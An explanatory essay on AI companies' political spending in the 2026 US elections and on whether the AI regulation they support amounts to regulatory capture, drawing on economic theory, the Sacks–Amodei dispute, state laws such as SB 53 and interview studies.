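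The networks could measure their influence by advertising in randomly chosen parts of a district and comparing the votes there with those elsewhere. Without such a test, researchers would need to compare funded candidates with similar candidates who received nothing, and account for donors picking candidates with better prospects.

A politician who wins may not vote as the donor hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. He then backed the kind of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal rules to ensure AI develops "carefully and transparently".

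### The change of tactics

By October 2026 both networks had become much more cautious. Sledge reports that they spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), which summarises the same investigation, puts their spending ahead of the general election at about $8.5 million.

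Sledge attributes this to public hostility towards AI and data centres. Arab48 describes a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in which about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by AI super PACs. People may exaggerate such reactions to pollsters, but a campaign manager would still take the result seriously.

Leading the Future says instead that it concentrated on primaries because its money does more there to make candidates known and influence their policies on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The strategy makes sense, but it doesn't explain why some of the network's donors pulled back. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested over the Bores race. In mid-October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would give no more.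 Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The network had just over $20 million left after the election and plans to spend again in 2028. Its 2026 total of at least $54 million was modest by the standards of American politics. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million. Elon Musk, who also runs a frontier developer, spent more than $445 million, though he has many political interests besides AI.

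(Estimates of the AI groups' spending vary. The two networks' own totals come to at least $117 million, while the tracker Tech Influence Watch counts $79 million spent by AI super PACs on House and Senate races. Spending on state elections, such as the one in Florida, accounts for some of the difference.)

### Prospects in the new Congress

Public opinion now favours supporters of regulation. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Wiener wants a federal law with independently verified safety standards and fines for companies that break them.

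But the industry's allies can still block a bill. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have at most 56, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed to the 60-vote rule after the election. A company that wants to stop a strict federal law needs only 41 reliable senators, so access to a few dozen politicians is valuable even when the public disagrees with them.

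The same rule makes it harder for Leading the Future to win its main demand, preemption, because overriding state laws takes a federal law, which needs 60 votes. If Congress passes nothing, the laws in California, New York and Illinois stay in force and other states can add their own. Fiefia plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would require developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Democrats have also just won full control of six more state governments.

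## Does regulation that companies support serve the public?

A company may back a law to make AI safer, to hurt a competitor, or to avoid a stricter law. Outsiders rarely have direct evidence of the motive, but they can examine what the law does and who shaped it.

### Theories of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. One of his examples was the United States' limits on oil imports, which added about $5 billion a year to the country's petroleum bill. By his figures, the industry would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash. But a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners, who would have taken a share.

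Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who could enter it. For example, the board that regulated American airlines had not let any new major carrier start since 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now associate it with his article.

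A critic in ProMarket thinks Stigler overclaimed by presenting this as the rule. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman. Requirements to test new drugs and the American banking reforms of 2010 may have done good overall, but large companies could bear the costs more easily than small ones, and many small banks closed.

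A company can even profit from a rule that costs it money. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant firm gains if its rivals' higher costs let it raise its price by more than its own average cost rises. In a hypothetical case, a safety rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in sales but half the revenue of one with $40 million. If the small developers close and the large one earns an extra $100 million from their customers, it gains $80 million after the cost of the rule.

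In 1983 Bruce Yandle, another economist, described alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, got more business when legal sellers were closed. Politicians could help both groups while talking only about morality. In AI, safety campaigners would be the Baptists, and large developers that expect to gain from regulation would be the bootleggers.

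A mixed alliance doesn't show that a rule is bad, however. *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a 2013 book edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, set a stricter standard for identifying capture. According to *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), they define capture as a regulator serving an industry or another special interest instead of the public.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, adapt work by Carpenter and others into a two-part standard for regulatory capture. The policy must go against the public interest, and industry influence on policymakers must have caused it. Suppose a company asks legislators to delete an audit clause that they had already decided to delete because there were no qualified auditors. This isn't capture, because the company's request didn't cause the deletion.

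### The accusations

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also mainly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

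Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them made no sense. He added that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue and had proposed an early version of it.

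Sacks's claim about the states is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's record. The company asked California to weaken SB 1047 and took no official position on New York's RAISE Act before it passed. But Sacks's broader argument doesn't depend on who started the state bills. In August 2026 Amodei responded to similar criticism from an investor, writing that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks then warned that a "DMV for AI", named after the offices that license American drivers, would leave models waiting for approval while China raced ahead.

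Kahn (2026) sides mostly with Amodei in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation needn't destroy competition, but a restaurant costs far less to start than a frontier developer. Even moderate extra costs could matter in an industry with so few companies.

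Some smaller developers also distrust the leading companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in September 2026 to leaving a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" in charge of safety. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he was especially worried by Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules so that companies could work together on safety. Gomez agreed the risks were real, but wanted the public and governments to find the solutions in consultation with industry.

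The public benefits if competing AI companies share a way to stop models from designing pathogens, but customers may pay more for old products if the companies agree to delay new ones. An exemption from antitrust law could allow the sharing without allowing the delays, provided that an antitrust authority approved each agreement.

Cohere has its own interests too, since distrust of Silicon Valley helps its sales. It sells models that customers can run on their own computers, out of reach of American companies and officials, and is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha in a deal that values the pair at about $20 billion, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). In Axios' *Cohere CEO good regulation will make for better business* (2023), Gomez welcomed regulation but wanted different rules for companies that sell to businesses,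 as Cohere does, than for those that sell to consumers.

Safety advocates often make the opposite accusation, that companies support weak rules to avoid strong ones. Hiscott worries that companies could gain control over their own oversight and create a false sense of safety. Imbue, a smaller developer, similarly argues in *Towards guardrails, not guidelines* that the leading companies dominate the policy agenda and propose toothless rules. It wants laws that put people before profit.

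Anthropic says it supports the rules that are achievable. According to The Decoder, Amodei described backing SB 53 as a practical step while Congress was making little progress. He told KQED that the bill could have gone further, but that the previous year's bill required tests so precise that they might soon have become outdated. He also said Anthropic didn't want to "stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition".

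The two accusations imply that companies would support different laws. A company that wants to burden its competitors should support costly rules that apply to small developers, while one that wants to avoid strong oversight should support rules that cost little to follow and that it can largely write itself.

### What the rules cost their supporters

SB 53 required little new work from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework. Illinois added a yearly audit, but the fines are still small. This fits the accusation that companies support weak rules better than it fits the other one. A current or former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested a third possibility. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up.

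A company that supports regulation to raise its rivals' costs would be acting selfishly, but the result could still be good for the public. If one developer tests its models carefully and another doesn't, a law requiring both to do so raises the second developer's costs and makes people safer. The law becomes harmful if it requires something expensive that the first developer already does but that doesn't improve safety.

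Amodei has since asked for rules that would burden Anthropic more. In a post of 30 November 2026, quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he set out five principles for legislation, including a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He also wrote that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

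Such costs count against the idea that Anthropic wants only weak rules. But it could still want rules that hold back its competitors, because a firm may accept a cost that hurts its rivals more. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic's plan to host outside evaluators permanently would give it an advantage only if governments forced competitors to do the same. The column also calls Anthropic both preacher and bootlegger, in Yandle's terms. A limit on the pace of AI development could also protect whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect.

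A company that sincerely wants more safety would ask for the same rules as one seeking a commercial advantage, since it would lose business if it slowed down alone. Its behavior when nobody follows its example is better evidence of its motives. If Anthropic kept delaying its models for years while competitors overtook it, a hidden commercial motive would become much less plausible.

### Who the thresholds protect

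The $500 million threshold in California and Illinois is strong evidence against the claim that these laws protect large developers from start-ups. Under that threshold, the developer with $40 million in sales in the earlier example would pay nothing for the audit and stay in business, while the large developer would lose $20 million. When Amodei defended the threshold in October 2025, Anthropic's sales were running at about $7 billion a year, 14 times the threshold.

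The exemption is slightly narrower than Amodei's statement implied. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that a developer below $500 million must still publish a short report if its model took enough computing power to train, covering basics such as the release date, the languages the model handles and its intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents. These duties would be light for a company that can afford to train such a model.

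Thresholds don't protect start-ups from every indirect harm, such as losing the open-weight models (ones anyone can download) that many of them build on. In July 2026, nearly every big AI company signed a letter supporting open-weight models, but Anthropic did not, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Amodei agreed that these models increase competition, and later said he wanted rules that left room for them while addressing their particular risks.

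A high revenue threshold also does not rebut the criticism that the rules are weak, and can support it. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups. After legislators raised it to $500 million, a developer with $300 million in revenue no longer had to publish a safety framework, however dangerous its models were.

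Stigler's theory could explain this generosity to smaller companies. He observed that small firms have more influence over political decisions than over a market. Under the oil import scheme, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest. Legislators may spare small developers because those developers are popular, regardless of what large developers want.

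### Public statements and private lobbying

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is the clearest case of a company's private position differing from its public one. While its leaders were publicly calling for AI regulation, OpenAI asked EU officials in a private document not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. *Reverse regulatory capture* cites this lobbying as a reason to require officials to disclose how they reach regulatory decisions. OpenAI had fair arguments for its position, but the public could judge them only after journalists obtained the document.

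No similar gap has been reported for Anthropic, which stated its objections to SB 1047 in a letter under its own name. But reporters have had less time to look for one, because Anthropic became a large company more recently.

Trade groups that include Google and Meta have opposed safety bills on which the companies themselves took no public position, so it is unclear where the companies stand. One congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade groups generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Two European interviewees thought that larger members may have more control over a group's decisions. A company could make its position clearer by announcing when it disagrees with its trade group.

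Outsiders can't apply this test thoroughly, because American lobbying reports list bills and subjects but usually not which side the company took. Legislators could publish the changes each company asks for. California's committees already do this in part when they summarise letters.

### Who sets and enforces the standard

A rule does little if the company writes the standard and chooses who checks it.

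| Rule | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mostly the developer | No required auditor | Attorney General |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Mostly the developer | Auditor chosen by the developer | Attorney General |
| FRONTIER Act verification (proposed) | Congress, with room for the verifier's judgement | Verifier licensed by the government | Federal government |
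| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Lawmakers, and independent experts who consulted industry | Developer, often with outside evaluators | European Commission |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | Auditor or evaluator chosen by each company | Nobody |

The accord does worst on this test, and the two American state laws do only somewhat better. California's committee acknowledged that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Hiscott defends such rules as a first step, which she expects to produce the evidence for stricter rules later. She compares them to nutrition labels, which list what is in food without banning any ingredient.

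So far, events support her view more than the fear that weak laws block strong ones. Illinois required audits less than a year after California passed a law without them. The danger is greater with federal preemption, because a weak national law could prevent any state from going further.

Pielemeier and colleagues describe how companies would share power with government. Anthropic wants a global standards body that could pause or slow model releases, as well as a national agency. Google presents self-certification to an industry-funded body as an alternative to letting the government block releases, so the accusation that companies support weak rules fits Google's plan better than Anthropic's.

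Some critics think Anthropic would have too much influence over its overseers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that the evaluator METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, so the family tie between Anthropic's president and a former research funder is weak evidence of bias. Assigning evaluators at random, which Anthropic supports, would address much of the concern.

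None of this proves capture as Wei and colleagues define it. The deletion of audits from SB 53 comes closest, because there is good evidence that opponents, several of them industry groups, influenced it. It is less clear whether the change harmed the public. The bill would have been stronger with audits, but Newsom had vetoed the previous bill and might have vetoed this one too, and the weakened bill was better than no law.

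### What policy experts reported in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with Europeans, including one Briton. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

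| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Companies choose what to reveal about their systems | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
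| Media capture | Companies influence coverage, for instance by sponsoring it | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies offer officials money or other benefits | 4 |

Interviewees worried far more about weak regulation, or none, than about rules that keep out competitors. Only three discussed effects on competition. One thought barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Another argued that AI developers weren't seeking protection from competitors because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason no longer applies, at least to Anthropic and OpenAI.

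One expert predicted that companies' voluntary frameworks would set the agenda for regulation, and California's law later required large developers to publish such frameworks. The prediction was accurate, but that doesn't show that the companies misled anyone, since legislators may have adopted the idea because it was useful.

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The interviews took place before California's legislature voted on SB 1047, so they don't show whether later laws changed this. Donations would probably rank higher today, after the spending on the 2026 elections.

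The sample was small and not random, and it excluded company employees, who know the most about what companies ask for in private. The study looked only for harmful influence. The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often it changed a law.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses news coverage instead. It defines 27 patterns of corporate influence and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common were narratives against regulation, such as the claim that it stifles innovation, and attempts to get around existing laws. This supports the experts' view that companies more often want less regulation. But arguing against a rule is regulatory capture only if the argument succeeds and the public is worse off.

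*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It adds that other groups, such as lawyers and teachers, might try to use an AI regulator to protect their jobs.

### How to use the industry's expertise

Officials can't avoid dealing with the companies. An agency that wants developers to report escape attempts needs to know what their monitoring systems record, and the people who run those systems know this best. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that fast innovation, concentrated resources and officials' lack of information make AI regulation especially prone to capture.

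One interviewee described a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former officials who had fought cybercrime. They mixed real expertise with points that suited their employer. An official with no technical staff would struggle to separate the two.

Other regulated industries have ways to limit this problem. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Companies must pay for the board, but the government appoints its members and approves its budget. Google's proposed body would be more independent if it worked this way. In many American states, an official consumer advocate argues for households when an electricity company wants to raise its prices. A similar advocate with access to the same confidential documents could challenge a developer's safety evidence.

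The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests, and its guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary. That limit on meetings would be too strict for AI, where officials need to learn from developers. Officials could still publish a list of their meetings and what each company asked for.

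A European interviewee thought the stage before a bill exists may be the most important, because the first draft determines what the law looks like. Alex Bores gave AI companies an early draft of the RAISE Act. Legislators who share drafts with companies could send them to independent researchers and consumer groups on the same day, and pay those who couldn't otherwise afford to respond.

Many agencies restrict officials from joining the companies they used to regulate. One interviewee expected companies to be eager to hire the people who wrote the first AI rules. An official who hopes for such a job may go easy on a future employer. A waiting period of a year or two would reduce the temptation, but it would make some engineers reluctant to work for the government.

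If government agencies paid more and hired more technical staff, officials could check companies' claims themselves, which would help with both problems. Meta's federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 cost almost twice the annual budget of the American institute that tests AI models.
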